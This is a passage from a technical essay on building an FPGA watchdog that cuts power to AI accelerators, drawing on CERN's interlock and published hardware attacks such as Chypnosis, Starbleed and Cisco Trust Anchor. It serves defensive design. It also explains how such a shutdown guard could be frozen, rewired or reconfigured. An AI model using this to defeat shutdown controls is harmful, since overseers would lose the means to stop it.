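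A drift of 26 minutes over a year would rarely matter for a single machine. It matters if many accelerators have to stop together, because a fast guard and a slow one could expire 53 minutes apart, or if operators renew each permission just before it expires. Shorter permissions reduce the problem, since the drift over a week is only 30 seconds.

It's safer to accept the drift in the guard's clock and set the expiry an hour early than to correct the drift using the host's time. Hostile software could supply a false time and postpone the expiry.

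Losing power is a bigger threat to a long count than drift. Flip-flops lose their contents when the supply fails, so if the guard started with a full year of permission each time, somebody could extend the permission forever by switching the guard off and on. The guard should start with no permission, or keep the count in a small battery-powered clock.

### If the guard's own oscillator stops

A cracked crystal or a failed solder joint can stop the watchdog's own clock, which leaves the relay closed. The watchdog therefore needs a way to detect that its clock has stopped.

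In the simplest clock-loss detector, a capacitor charges through a resistor and every clock pulse discharges it, so the voltage stays low while the clock runs. With a resistor of 10,000 ohms and a capacitor of 100 picofarads, the voltage climbs to 63% of the supply within a microsecond of the last pulse, and a comparator outside the FPGA can then cut the relay's current. This circuit detects a stopped clock but would miss one running 10% slow, because the capacitor would still discharge in time.

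Comparing two clocks catches smaller errors. Intel's *Drive-on-Chip with Functional Safety Design Example* (2024), a motor-control reference design, contains a clock checker that measures one clock against a fixed reference and reports whether the clock's frequency is within set limits. The guard could use a second crystal to time one millisecond and count its main clock's edges in that time, which should total 50,000. Two crystals, each with an error of 50 parts per million, could shift the count by five, so a limit of 50 either way would catch an error of 0.1% without false alarms. The check doesn't show which crystal is wrong, but the guard can trip in either case.

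The comparison has to run on the second clock, because logic driven by the main clock would stop when that clock did. If both oscillators fail together, perhaps because they share a power supply, neither can be used to detect the other's failure.

The third method can detect a stopped clock without relying on another clock. The FPGA flips its output every 500 clock edges, producing a 50 kHz signal, instead of holding it at 1. A small transformer passes this signal to a rectifier, which turns it into steady current for the relay's coil. Transformers pass only changing signals, so an output stuck at 0 or 1 delivers no current and the relay opens. This covers a stopped clock, a dead FPGA and the stuck output that de-energise-to-trip cannot handle by itself. IEC 61508 calls the approach "dynamic principles".

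The standard does not generally rely on fail-safe design, because many of the systems it covers are too complex. Under the standard, fail-safe design may still be valuable where failure modes are well defined and complexity is relatively low, which seems to fit the guard's output stage. The rest of the guard fits less well, because the circuit that flips the output could keep working while the heartbeat timer was broken, and the relay would stay closed. The detectors above are also designed for accidental clock failures, which are easier to handle than deliberate interference.

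### CERN's beam interlock

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses this kind of alternating signal to protect the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres in circumference. When a fault occurs, magnets have to divert the particle beam into a graphite block before the beam damages the machine. A particle completes a lap in about 90 microseconds, so the beam would go round more than 1,200 times in the guard's 112 milliseconds.

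In *Evaluation of an SFP Based Test Loop for a Future Upgrade*, Secondo, Galilée and colleagues describe the interlock, in which a generator sends a regular signal around the ring through optical fibres. Controllers along the way pass the signal on only while every system connected to them permits the beam. If one system withdraws its permission, its controller breaks the loop, and the dump system removes the beam when the signal stops arriving. A cut fibre or a failed generator has the same effect. Each beam has two channels, which run in opposite directions at 9.375 and 8.375 MHz.

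Experience showed that when a controller switched from the regular signal to a constant level, the optical transmitter could ring, and these oscillations could briefly match the frequency that means "permitted". CERN responded by using a second frequency, 920 kHz, to mean "not permitted". An FPGA tells the two apart by counting cycles for 3.2 microseconds, which is long enough for 30 cycles of the 9.375 MHz "permitted" signal but only about three of the slower one. If neither frequency arrives, the link is probably broken.

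Secondo and colleagues ran the new loop alongside the working interlock from July 2017 to October 2018. The new loop missed none of the requests in 1,832 dump events, and its reaction time was on average within half a microsecond of the working interlock's. That is a good result for a prototype, but it shows only, with 95% confidence, that the new loop misses fewer than about one request in 600.

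CERN's targets are far stricter. In *Design Considerations for CERN's Second-Generation Beam Interlock System*, Romera, Bolton and colleagues give them as less than one false dump a year and less than one missed dump in 1,000 years. No test can confirm the second figure, so it rests on an analysis of how each component can fail.

The LHC also has a version of the shared-clock problem, because its beam dump system takes its timing from the machine it protects. The dump magnets need a moment to reach full strength, so they normally fire while a gap in the beam is passing, and the system times this from the frequency at which the particles circulate. CERN's *LBDS Audit* (2007), a review by outside experts, judged the dump system sound but said this dependency in particular needed more discussion and documentation. CERN has a board that sends a second dump request without waiting for the gap,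 in case the synchronised path fails.

The interlock is much larger than the guard. Colinet, Bolton and colleagues report in *Testing Aspects of the CERN Beam Interlock System* that the new version needs more than 3,000 circuit boards and 120,000 lines of firmware and supporting scripts. They describe the old version's 15 years of operation as flawless. Automated tests of the new version, which run for 108 hours a week, found several problems, including rare ones that they think would otherwise have gone unnoticed. CERN plans to install it in the LHC during a long shutdown. According to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3 incoming*, the shutdown was scheduled to start on 29 June 2026 and last 47 months.

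Other laboratories build similar interlocks. *Modular Hardware, Firmware, and Control-System Integration* (2026) describes one at the European Spallation Source, a neutron source under construction in Sweden. The interlock connects about 250 systems, most of them FPGA-based, and must stop the beam within microseconds. As in the nuclear plants, the connected systems are not adversaries that would forge a permission.

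### False shutdowns, missed shutdowns and voting

CERN's targets for false and missed beam dumps differ by a factor of 1,000 because a false dump interrupts physics for some hours, while a missed one could wreck the collider. The guard's owner has to weigh false shutdowns against missed ones in the same way, on a smaller scale.

Using several guards shifts the balance. Suppose that in a given year each guard has a 10% chance of a false trip and a 1% chance of failing to respond to a genuine emergency, and that guards fail independently. If false trips also last long enough to overlap, the chances are:

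| Arrangement | False shutdown | Missed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 1% |
| Two guards, either can cut power | 19% | 0.01% |
| Two guards, both must agree | 1% | 2% |
| Three guards, any two can cut power | 2.8% | 0.03% |

If there is one emergency in the year, a second guard that can cut power alone is worth adding when a missed shutdown is more than about nine times as bad as a false one. Compared with that pair, three guards that vote by majority cause far fewer false shutdowns but are slightly more likely to miss a necessary one. Ignoring the cost of the third guard, the pair is better only if a missed shutdown is more than about 800 times as bad as a false one. At CERN, where the ratio is extreme, either channel can dump the beam.

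The weakest assumption here is that the guards fail independently. If one in 20 dangerous failures has a cause that disables every guard at once, the pair's chance of a missed shutdown rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%, and most of that comes from the shared cause. A third guard of the same design wouldn't reduce the risk from the shared cause. CERN's first interlock had both channels on one board, so Romera and colleagues moved them to separate boards. They left the two frequency generators on a single board because losing a generator can only cause a false dump.

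Filtering is a cheaper way to reduce false trips. When Romera and colleagues exposed their interface boards to radiation, particles hitting the optocouplers caused 27 false dump requests. The remedy was a filter that ignores very brief interruptions. Such a filter also delays every genuine request by the length of the longest interruption it ignores. This delay matters more at CERN than it would for the guard, whose relay already takes milliseconds.

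A single voting chip could defeat all three guards by failing, so relay contacts can take the majority vote instead. Each guard operates two contacts, and the accelerator's supply runs through three parallel branches. The first branch has one contact from A and one from B, the second has B and C, and the third has A and C. Current flows only while at least two guards hold their contacts closed. If one contact welds shut, the supply is still cut when all three guards trip, because the other contact in that branch opens.

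A welded contact still has to be found before a second one welds. IEC 61508 describes relays whose contacts are rigidly linked, so that if the main contact welds shut, a second contact that normally closes when the relay releases cannot close. A guard that monitors this second contact can block a restart after a trip if the relay did not fully open. But this check cannot detect a weld while the relay stays closed, which may be for a year. With three guards, staff can trip each one in turn and check its contacts while the other two keep the accelerator running.

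## Can an attacker stop or disturb an independent clock?

Host software cannot slow or stop the guard's oscillator, but a person with physical access to the board can. A crystal oscillator consists of a slice of quartz that vibrates at a fixed rate and an amplifier that keeps it vibrating. The amplifier needs a steady voltage, both parts work properly only within a certain temperature range, and the clock signal reaches the FPGA along a copper track that an attacker can cut. Dumitru, Moos and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Borrowed Time* that clock-failure detectors are generally not designed to handle an attacker who knows the design and has physical access to the device.

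Most research on deliberately stopping clocks is about stealing secret keys from chips. The guard, as described so far, has no key, so the question here is whether the same methods would prevent it from cutting the accelerator's power.

### Why key thieves stop clocks

A chip that encrypts data keeps its key, or values computed from it, in flip-flops. These values normally change within nanoseconds, too quickly for the most precise measuring methods. If the clock stops, the values stop changing and a laboratory has time to measure them. For example, it can scan the back of the chip with an infrared laser or measure the small current that the chip draws at rest, which depends slightly on the stored bits.

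Dumitru and colleagues recovered a full encryption key from one FPGA circuit with 1,500 measurements of this resting current. With 16,000 measurements, they recovered part of the key from a second circuit, even though it split its secrets into random-looking pieces, a common defence against power measurements. They note that many chips have an exposed clock pin, where an attacker can replace the oscillator's signal with another. The guard's FPGA takes its clock through such a pin.

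The defence Borrowed Time monitors the clock and overwrites the secrets if it stops. One version uses a phase-locked loop, which signals when it loses its reference clock. The other sends the clock down a chain of gates and compares the signal at several points. A 50 MHz clock switches between 1 and 0 every 10 nanoseconds, so a chain with a total delay of more than 10 nanoseconds contains both values while the clock runs. If every point has the same value, the clock has stopped.

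In the Borrowed Time experiments, an attacker had to wait at least 200 microseconds after stopping the clock before measurements became useful. The defence cleared the secrets in less than one microsecond, and a million measurements taken with it in place showed no sign of the key.

### Chypnosis

Borrowed Time was vulnerable because overwriting a register takes working gates and a clock edge. Two of its designers later joined a team that exploited this weakness. *Chypnosis*, a 2025 preprint accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes how a very fast drop in supply voltage can halt a chip before its defences respond.

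A flip-flop needs less voltage to hold a bit than gates need to change one. Between those two levels, a chip keeps its memory but cannot compute, a state the team calls hibernation. The buffers that carry the clock across the chip also stop, so the flip-flops receive no clock edges even if the external oscillator is running normally. If the voltage rises again, the chip continues from where it stopped. If it falls further, an SRAM-based FPGA eventually loses its configuration.

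The team tested AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7, which hold their configuration in SRAM, and Microchip's PolarFire SoC, which holds it in flash. To confirm that the logic had stopped, they photographed the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. A test circuit emitted visible light in the images at normal voltage but none in hibernation.

The speed of the drop made the difference. The voltage sensors on both makers' chips raised an alarm when the voltage fell slowly, but a fast drop had these results:

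| Protection | Result of a fast voltage drop |
|---|---|
| Borrowed Time, both versions | Alarm, but the secrets stayed in place |
| AMD's built-in voltage sensor | No alarm |
| PolarFire's anti-tamper circuit | Often no alarm and no erasure |
| OpenTitan's alert handler | Keys stayed in place |

AMD's sensor missed the drop at every clock frequency tested, while PolarFire's circuit missed it more often when its clock ran slowly.

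OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, the component that all later security checks assume is correct. Its alert handler collects alarms and can respond by resetting the chip or erasing keys. Software normally responds first, which takes hundreds of microseconds. The test enabled a faster hardware route that needs only four clock cycles, or 167 nanoseconds, but the attack still evaded it. The test ran OpenTitan on a Kintex-7 with AMD's voltage sensor, so the result may not apply to a manufactured OpenTitan chip with different sensors.

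The team used a laser to read a register in the hibernating chips. They also recovered the first byte of an encryption key from these chips by measuring how the power wiring reflected radio signals, and they argue that repeating the measurement would yield the remaining bytes.

These attacks require possession of the device. The attacker has to take over the chip's core power supply, remove the capacitors that smooth it, and usually practise on another chip of the same type. The laser equipment is expensive, but laboratories rent it out for a few hundred dollars an hour. CLKSCREW and Plundervolt needed only software, because the host controlled the victim's clock or voltage. Host software could attempt something like Chypnosis on the guard only if it controlled the guard's regulator.

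### The fix, the manufacturers and the cold

The team's remedy is to clear registers through their asynchronous reset, which needs no clock edge and still worked during hibernation. But resetting a whole key to zeros would cause a burst of current that reveals how many ones it contained. Each secret bit therefore occupies two flip-flops, one that resets to 0 and one that resets to 1. The bit goes into one at random and its opposite into the other, so the size of the burst is random. The new design withstood the attack on both makers' chips. In a small encryption circuit, it nearly tripled the number of lookup tables and cut the top speed from 197 to 151 MHz.

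Microchip and AMD both published notices in September 2025. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) lists the PolarFire SoC as affected, and AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists the Kintex-7 and Artix-7 families. When AMD revised its notice in December 2025, it was still investigating twelve other product lines. Both companies advise customers to add a clock monitor and an asynchronous reset to their designs. AMD believes these measures can work but has not confirmed it. Microchip thinks an attacker is extremely unlikely to extract, during programming, the keys that protect the configuration, because programming is rare and usually happens in a trusted place.

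A year later, *Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) showed that cooling the chip defeats the recommended fix. Gates in many modern chips slow down in the cold, and so does a clock detector made from a chain of them. The team put the improved detector into a reduced version of OpenTitan on an AMD Spartan-7. At room temperature, it detected the voltage drop and wiped the key. In a cold chamber a few degrees above the temperature alarm's −40 °C threshold, it reacted too late and the key survived. The result depends on the chip and on where the detector sits on it, since some paths speed up in the cold.

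Cooling with liquid nitrogen stopped the clocks on three FPGAs without electrical tampering. The clock circuits failed at temperatures between about −100 and −176 °C, while the stored data survived. On one chip, the temperature sensor ran from the clock that failed, so it continued to output its last reading as the chip got colder.

The result closest to the guard's case involved a separate oscillator on the Spartan-7 board. The oscillator's signal briefly slowed by more than 10% and then recovered, even though the nitrogen did not touch it directly. A brief slowdown of about that size would do the guard little harm, and the check against a second crystal would catch it unless both crystals slowed together.

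Dana and colleagues propose surrounding the detector with 1,500 small oscillating circuits that heat the chip when it gets too cold. These heaters restored the detector's reaction time, but they need about 4,500 lookup tables, far more than the whole guard uses.

### What happens if someone freezes the guard?

These experiments show that an attacker who physically has the device can halt an FPGA, keep its memory intact and prevent it from erasing secrets. None of them tested a circuit designed to shut something down. The effect of a halt on the guard depends on what its relay does when the logic stops.

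Suppose the guard held its relay closed with a steady 1, and an attacker froze the guard 30 milliseconds after a heartbeat. An FPGA's output pins usually have a separate supply from its core, so the pin might keep driving the relay. *Chypnosis* doesn't settle whether it would, so a designer should assume that it would. As with a stopped clock, neither the timer nor the power check would act. When the voltage returned an hour later, the timer would continue from 1,500,000, and the guard would have no record of that hour.

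With the alternating output, the same freeze causes a shutdown, because the relay's coil loses its current once the signal stops changing. Hibernation, which is a successful attack on a chip protecting a key, therefore trips this version of the guard.

Freezing could still delay a long countdown. If somebody froze the guard for a month during a one-year permission, the permission would expire a month late. The accelerator would be off during that month, so its total running time wouldn't increase, but the delay would matter if the permission was meant to end on a particular date. A battery-powered clock on a separate chip would avoid this, provided the attacker could not freeze it too.

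Somebody with this much access could also bridge the relay with a wire, which is far easier. An attack would be worth more effort if all the guards checked permissions with the same secret key, because the attacker could take one guard to a laboratory, extract the key and forge permissions for all the others. Giving each guard its own key would limit the damage to one machine. Digital signatures would be better still, because the guard would need only a public key to check them and would hold no secret to steal. However, they take far more logic than the hundred blocks the guard uses now.

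### Clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses

An attacker may prefer to make a running circuit compute wrongly for an instant. A clock glitch does this by adding an extra pulse between two regular ones, which leaves signals on the longer paths too little time to arrive. According to *SoK*, experiments with precisely timed glitches have reproduced the same fault every time.

An attacker's obvious target in the guard is the record of a trip. The majority vote of three flip-flops may not protect it, because all three share a clock and a glitch can make them fail together. A second record outside the FPGA, such as a relay that stays open until somebody resets it, would not depend on that clock.

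In electromagnetic fault injection, an attacker holds a coil close to the chip to induce currents in its wiring, without connecting anything to the clock or power supply. Recent work such as *EMMap* (2025), which maps where pulses cause faults, covers microcontrollers. A pulse can also disturb the flip-flops in pure logic, even though pure logic has no instructions to corrupt.

*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes an on-chip monitor that detected voltage dips of 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds, less than half the guard's clock period. The researchers also tested it against radio interference and temperature changes, but lacked the equipment to test it against strong electromagnetic pulses. Such a monitor would be useful in the guard if its alarm could open the relay without relying on the disturbed logic.

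### Attacks from a neighbouring circuit

An attacker who can run a circuit on a shared FPGA does not need physical access to it. In *FPGAhammer*, Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori (2018) placed an attacking circuit and an encryption circuit in separate regions of one chip, with no logical connection between them. The attacking circuit repeatedly switched a large load on and off, which lowered the voltage they shared and caused timing errors precise enough to reveal the encryption key.

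*DoS-FPGA* (Nassar, Machauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that could work even if cloud companies limited each customer to a small part of the chip. It uses several small circuits, each occupying at most 15% of the chip, which coordinate by sensing one another's voltage disturbances. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 30% without coordination, and evaded existing defences. Scanners that inspect designs before loading miss some harmful ones, and one runtime detector needs 20 microseconds to react, by which time the damage may be done. The paper adds that commercial platforms still rarely let several customers share an FPGA at the same time, partly because of these risks.

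An attack can cause damage that lasts after it ends. In *How to render cloud FPGAs useless*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker conference, Dirk reported crashing rented Amazon FPGAs by drawing three times the permitted power, after which most were unavailable for hours. In laboratory tests that stayed within the power limit, a few wires became up to 70% slower within days. In the worst case, if every part of the guard's slowest path slowed by 70%, its delay would rise from 14 to 23.8 nanoseconds, too long for a 20-nanosecond clock period, but the tests aged only some wires.

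A neighbour may also interfere with what the chip loads. In *FLARE*, a disturbance during partial reconfiguration sent one user's circuit to another user's region. On a shared chip, a misdirected circuit could overwrite the guard.

On chips that combine an FPGA with an ordinary processor, the two sides can also disturb each other. *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* (2022) describes FPGA logic that caused errors in software running on the processor next to it. A guard built into the spare FPGA area of the host's processor chip would lose much of its electrical independence from the host.

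### Design consequences

The guard's FPGA should contain only the guard and have a supply that powers nothing else. The board should keep its full set of capacitors close to the chip, because they slow any voltage drop. Chypnosis and Chypothermia both removed capacitors or used boards without them to make the voltage drop fast. An attacker with a soldering iron can also remove them, so the capacitors delay a determined attacker but do not stop one.

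The voltage monitor has to be outside the FPGA and able to cut the relay's current without using the FPGA's clock or logic. By the earlier delay formula, the guard's slowest path takes 16.6 nanoseconds at 0.9 volts, so a monitor that trips at that voltage acts while the timer is still counting correctly. The monitor should draw its power from the same supply as the relay's coil, so that if the supply fails and the monitor stops working, the relay still opens.

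This arrangement avoids the problem that defeated the key-protecting chips, whose response had to finish before the falling voltage disabled it. The guard's monitor has its own power, so it can act after the FPGA has frozen. In a very brief dip, the voltage may recover before the relay has had time to move. The monitor should therefore hold its alarm for at least a tenth of a second and trigger a relay that stays open until somebody presses reset.

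Temperature limits can be much stricter in a heated data centre than in the published experiments. Dana and colleagues explain that equipment for drones or the Arctic cannot treat severe cold as an attack. A guard in a heated data centre can trip at 5 °C, long before the cold slows its detectors much. The temperature sensor should be separate from the FPGA, and the guard should treat a missing or stuck reading as a fault.

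None of this stops someone from rewiring the board. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) places physical attacks through the back of the chip outside the threat model for its 7-series FPGAs and advises keeping systems closed. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) suggests tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures where the risk is higher. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-responsive one acts immediately, here by opening the relay.

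The enclosure should cover the relay, the power sensor and the wiring to the accelerator as well as the FPGA, or an intruder can bypass the guard. The enclosure's tamper sensor also needs a battery so that it can record an opening while the power is off and keep the relay open at the next start. Without one, an intruder could switch everything off, open the box, modify the guard and start it again.

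## Who can rewrite the logic after it is installed?

An intruder who opens the enclosure can disable the guard without touching its wiring by loading a configuration that replaces the circuit. If the new configuration sets all eight cells of the relay's lookup table to 1, the guard never trips again. The proof that a trip lasts until reset is still correct, but it applies only to the original circuit.

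### Routes to the configuration

*JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) lists five interfaces through which recent FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD, accept a configuration. The danger of each depends on what the board's designer has connected to it.

| Route | What happens | Does it take physical access? |
|---|---|---|
| External flash memory | The FPGA loads an altered file at the next start | Yes, unless the host can write to the memory |
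| Debug port | A new configuration goes straight into the chip | Yes, unless a networked processor controls the port |
| Remote update | The device's own update routine installs the file | No |
| Attached processor | Its boot code or firmware loads the file | No, if hostile software can influence that code |
| Internal reconfiguration | Logic on the chip rewrites other logic | No, if the attacker already has logic on the chip |

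An SRAM-based FPGA reloads its configuration from the external memory at every start, so that memory is the most useful target for a lasting change. A change made through the debug port to the SRAM cells alone disappears when the power goes off. According to *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, a 2026 survey of hardware reverse engineering, researchers usually obtain a configuration by reading the external memory or tapping the wires that lead from it.

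The debug port is a set of pins that engineers use to program the chip and find faults. Using it requires physical access to the machine, unless a designer has connected the pins to a management processor so that technicians can work remotely.

The internal port is the least protected. *JustSTART* explains that the chip treats it as trusted, so it lacks most of the security features of the external interfaces. The guard does not need this port, and a reviewer can check the netlist to confirm that nothing in the design connects to it.

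If the guard's chip has no processor, takes no remote updates and shares no configuration wires with the host, its logic can be rewritten only by the first two routes, which both require physical access to the board. One widely sold router did not meet one of these conditions.

### Cisco's Trust Anchor

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013. In the ASR 1001-X router, the module was a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA that checked the router's start-up software and reset the main processor if the check failed. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) showed that software running on the router could permanently disable the reset.

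The main fault was that the FPGA loaded its configuration from flash memory that the router's operating system could write to. Neither Cisco's update program nor the driver it used checked who had made a new configuration file, and the FPGA had no means of checking either.

Kataria and colleagues disabled the reset by changing 15 bytes. They considered it infeasible to reconstruct the FPGA's logic, but they only had to stop its output from reaching the processor. They also corrected the file's checksums, which protect against accidental damage but not against someone who can calculate new ones. The altered configuration also blocked further updates, so Cisco could not have repaired it the same way.

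There were two lesser faults. The reset came about 100 seconds after a failed check, and the unverified software ran until then, which gave the researchers time to study the system. Also, nothing checked whether the FPGA still held its original configuration once the router was in service.

Cisco (2019) attributed the problem to an improper check in the code that manages FPGA updates. According to its advisory, an attacker needs elevated privileges on the router's operating system. Red Balloon had found a second flaw, in the router's web interface, that could give an attacker those privileges, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-012* (2019) warned that the two flaws together might allow an attack over a network. CIRCL's *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability* (2019) adds that an exploit for one hardware platform is unlikely to work on another. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*,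 Cisco publicly disputed that the first flaw affected Trust Anchor and knew of no attack code in circulation.

Requiring elevated privileges is a reasonable defence for a router, where most attackers start without them. It does not protect the guard, because hostile software with full control of the host already has those privileges.

Repairs were slow. Cisco offered no workaround, and fixing most devices required someone to reprogram a low-level component on site. Red Balloon reported the flaw in November 2018, and a November 2019 version of the advisory still listed a fix due in January 2020.

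Kataria and colleagues doubted that patches would be enough, because the design still relied on a reprogrammable chip for a function that should never change. They recommended a root of trust that demonstrably cannot be altered, and continuous checks of every component while the device runs. They also suggested filling the FPGA's unused space with dummy logic, so that an intruder has less room to add anything, and advised against letting an FPGA pin control a processor's reset.

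That last recommendation seems to rule out the guard, whose relay depends on one pin. The guard's alternating output answers part of the objection, because cutting off the signal opens the relay, whereas Cisco's router kept running when the researchers cut off its reset signal. But an attacker who can load an entire configuration needs only a counter that flips the pin every 500 clock edges to keep the relay closed. The secrecy of the configuration format doesn't prevent this, at least for older chips, because an attacker no longer needs the manufacturer's software to make a configuration. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (2026) describes a tool that runs in a web browser and produces configurations for the same family as Cisco's FPGA.

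### Starbleed and JustSTART

Many FPGAs can check a configuration before running it. Encryption keeps the design secret, and authentication lets the chip reject a file that the chip's owner did not make. The guard needs authentication much more than encryption, since its rule works just as well if everyone knows it.

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) reported an attack, called Starbleed, that defeats both the encryption and the verification of the configuration file on Xilinx's Virtex-6 and 7-series chips (Spartan-7, Artix-7, Kintex-7 and Virtex-7). The attack exploits two design errors. The chip acts on commands in the decrypted file before verifying the file, and the verification key is inside the encrypted part, so anyone who breaks the encryption can also forge a valid file.

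The researchers estimated that recovering a configuration would take from 18 minutes for the smallest chip they listed to 26 hours for the largest. The attack on Virtex-6 was less complete, because two of every 32 bits stayed hidden. The damage is much worse if a manufacturer uses one key for a whole product line, because a file forged with one device will work on all of them.

Xilinx said in a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Starbleed vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs* that the only proven way to carry out the Starbleed attack required close physical access. Paar said in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) that a remote attack was also possible. Whether an attacker can do it remotely depends on the board. If a networked processor controls the configuration port, an intruder who takes over that processor has the access the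 attack needs.

No patch exists because the faulty checks are part of the silicon, so fixing the flaw means replacing the chip. *The Unpatchable Silicon* suggests adding a circuit to the board that cuts the power and erases the key when it detects the attack, but describes this only as a way to make the attack harder.

Xilinx had already changed the design in its UltraScale and UltraScale+ families, and the researchers could not make Starbleed work on them. Four years later, *JustSTART* reported a different flaw in those families, also in the silicon. If the owner had set the chip to require a signature but not encryption, an attacker could make it start an unsigned configuration. The flaw was found by automatically generating altered configurations and watching how the chips responded, using equipment that could test about two million configurations a day.

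AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirms the vulnerability, and AMD recommends programming a fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted files. This blocks the attack, which doesn't get past the decryption. The fix is awkward for a device like the guard, whose designer would sensibly have chosen signatures alone. *JustSTART* cites a US Department of Defense report that recommends only authentication against swapped configurations, so a careful engineer following that advice could have chosen the vulnerable setting.

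Encrypting the configuration also disables readback, the function that lets an engineer compare the circuit on the chip with the intended file. *GRACIDIT* (2026), a study of signal delays in UltraScale+ chips, used unencrypted configurations for this reason. According to *JustSTART*, the trusted internal port can still read the configuration. An owner who wants both encryption and an independent check may therefore have to add logic that uses this port, which a cautious designer would leave unused.

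### Chips with a built-in processor

Some chips combine an FPGA with a processor that loads the configuration. Xilinx had said that one of these, the Zynq-7000, resisted Starbleed because its boot process authenticated every file. In *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot*, Ravi, Jati and Bhasin (2024) found a flaw in the boot loader, the program that does part of this authentication. The loader read a table from external memory twice, verified the second copy and then used the first. An attacker who could change the memory between the two reads could bypass a 2,048-bit RSA signature check and then recover the encrypted configuration as Starbleed does.

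The flaw had been in the published boot loader for more than ten years. Ravi and colleagues did not complete a practical attack, because their equipment worked only with a slightly modified boot loader, which a real attacker could not have installed. They expect better hardware to remove this limitation. Xilinx released a patch 17 days after receiving the report. It could not patch Starbleed, so a check in software has the advantage that it can be corrected, provided that owners install the new version.

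Later chips of this type have had similar flaws. On the Zynq UltraScale+, a small management processor handles requests from other software, such as reading back the FPGA's configuration or writing permanent fuses. AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware*, first published in July 2025, explains that this processor's firmware did not check whether the requesting software was allowed to use the memory it named. AMD added a check in its 2025.2 tools, but the designer has to switch it on and define the permitted memory ranges. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* describes a similar missing check in a newer family, where the services include reloading configuration files.

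In a related case, AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025) reports that the firmware did not check whether a request came from secure or ordinary software before deciding whether to allow the operation. AMD rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in November 2025.

| AMD family | Published weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 7-series and Virtex-6 | Starbleed defeats encryption and authentication | Replace the chip |
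| Zynq-7000 | Boot loader verifies one copy of a table and uses another | Install the 2022 patch |
| UltraScale and UltraScale+ | JustSTART defeats authentication used without encryption | Program the fuse that forces encryption |
| Zynq UltraScale+ | Firmware services skip access checks | Update the firmware and switch on the new checks |

In 2026, AMD published two more notices about the 7-series, both on attacks that read signals optically through the back of the chip. One attack could recover an encrypted configuration from the wires that carry data for the chip's integrity check. The other exploits a leak at the internal port and affects designs that decrypt new configurations in the programmable logic. *The Unpatchable Silicon* had proposed that kind of decryption for newer chips because owners could update it. Both attacks reveal a configuration but do not replace it, so they matter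 little to a guard whose design is public.

This list is of little use for comparing AMD with its competitors. Of the 16 studies of configuration formats tabulated in *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, 14 covered AMD chips and only one covered Intel's. A manufacturer with no published flaws may simply have attracted fewer researchers. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) concludes that engineers have to assess FPGA security one platform at a time.

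Manufacturers continue to add protection to new chips. IT Brief UK reports that a forthcoming AMD family will offer authenticated operation and cryptography that meets CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. AMD plans to supply the family until at least 2045. Outsiders have had little chance to test it, and the flaws in earlier families took years to emerge.

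### Do the 2026 advances in codebreaking matter?

In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in cryptography, including signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, from July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was not yet in use. Of the AMD chips described above, the Zynq-7000, UltraScale and UltraScale+ use RSA instead, and the 7-series and Virtex-6 have no public-key signature scheme. An attacker can forge an RSA signature by factoring the large number in the public key. In September, PostQuantum.com reported that Claude had helped to factor an 896-bit RSA number. The Zynq-7000 uses a 2,048-bit number, which takes about 35 billion times as much work to factor, by the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers this large.

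The published results do not break the signatures on these chips. In every case above, the attackers got around the cryptography because a chip or program used it wrongly or not at all. The public record may be incomplete, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI said in December that they had restricted access to some of their cryptographic findings. A signature check built into silicon cannot switch to a new scheme if the old one fails, so the equipment has to rely on one algorithm for its whole working life, which Kataria and colleagues put at one to two decades for network equipment.

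### What each defence costs

The defences differ mainly in who can still make a change, and how much trouble it is.

| Defence | What it prevents | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-time configuration | Any later change to the circuit | Every correction needs a new chip |
| Write protection in hardware | Changes by software | Every update needs a visit |
| Signature check before loading | Files from anyone without the key | Fails if the key leaks or the check is faulty |
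| Rollback protection | Return to an old version with a known flaw | Also blocks a return to an old version that worked |
| Readback check | Undetected changes after loading | Needs a second chip, and encryption may block it |
| Approval by several parties | Changes by one corrupt or careless person | Slows urgent repairs |

Many flash memories have a pin that blocks writing, and a simple removable link on the guard's board can hold that pin in the protected state. Software cannot change the link the way it could change a register setting. The link protects only the memory, so the designer also has to leave the debug port unconnected or cover it.

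A signature check makes remote updates possible, but a valid signature shows only that the key's owner once approved a file. Suppose version 1 of the guard ignores some overloads and version 2 corrects this. An attacker could reinstall version 1, whose signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up, often made of fuses. The chip rejects any file whose version number is lower than the counter. If version 3 is worse than version 2, the engineers have to reissue version 2 as version 4.

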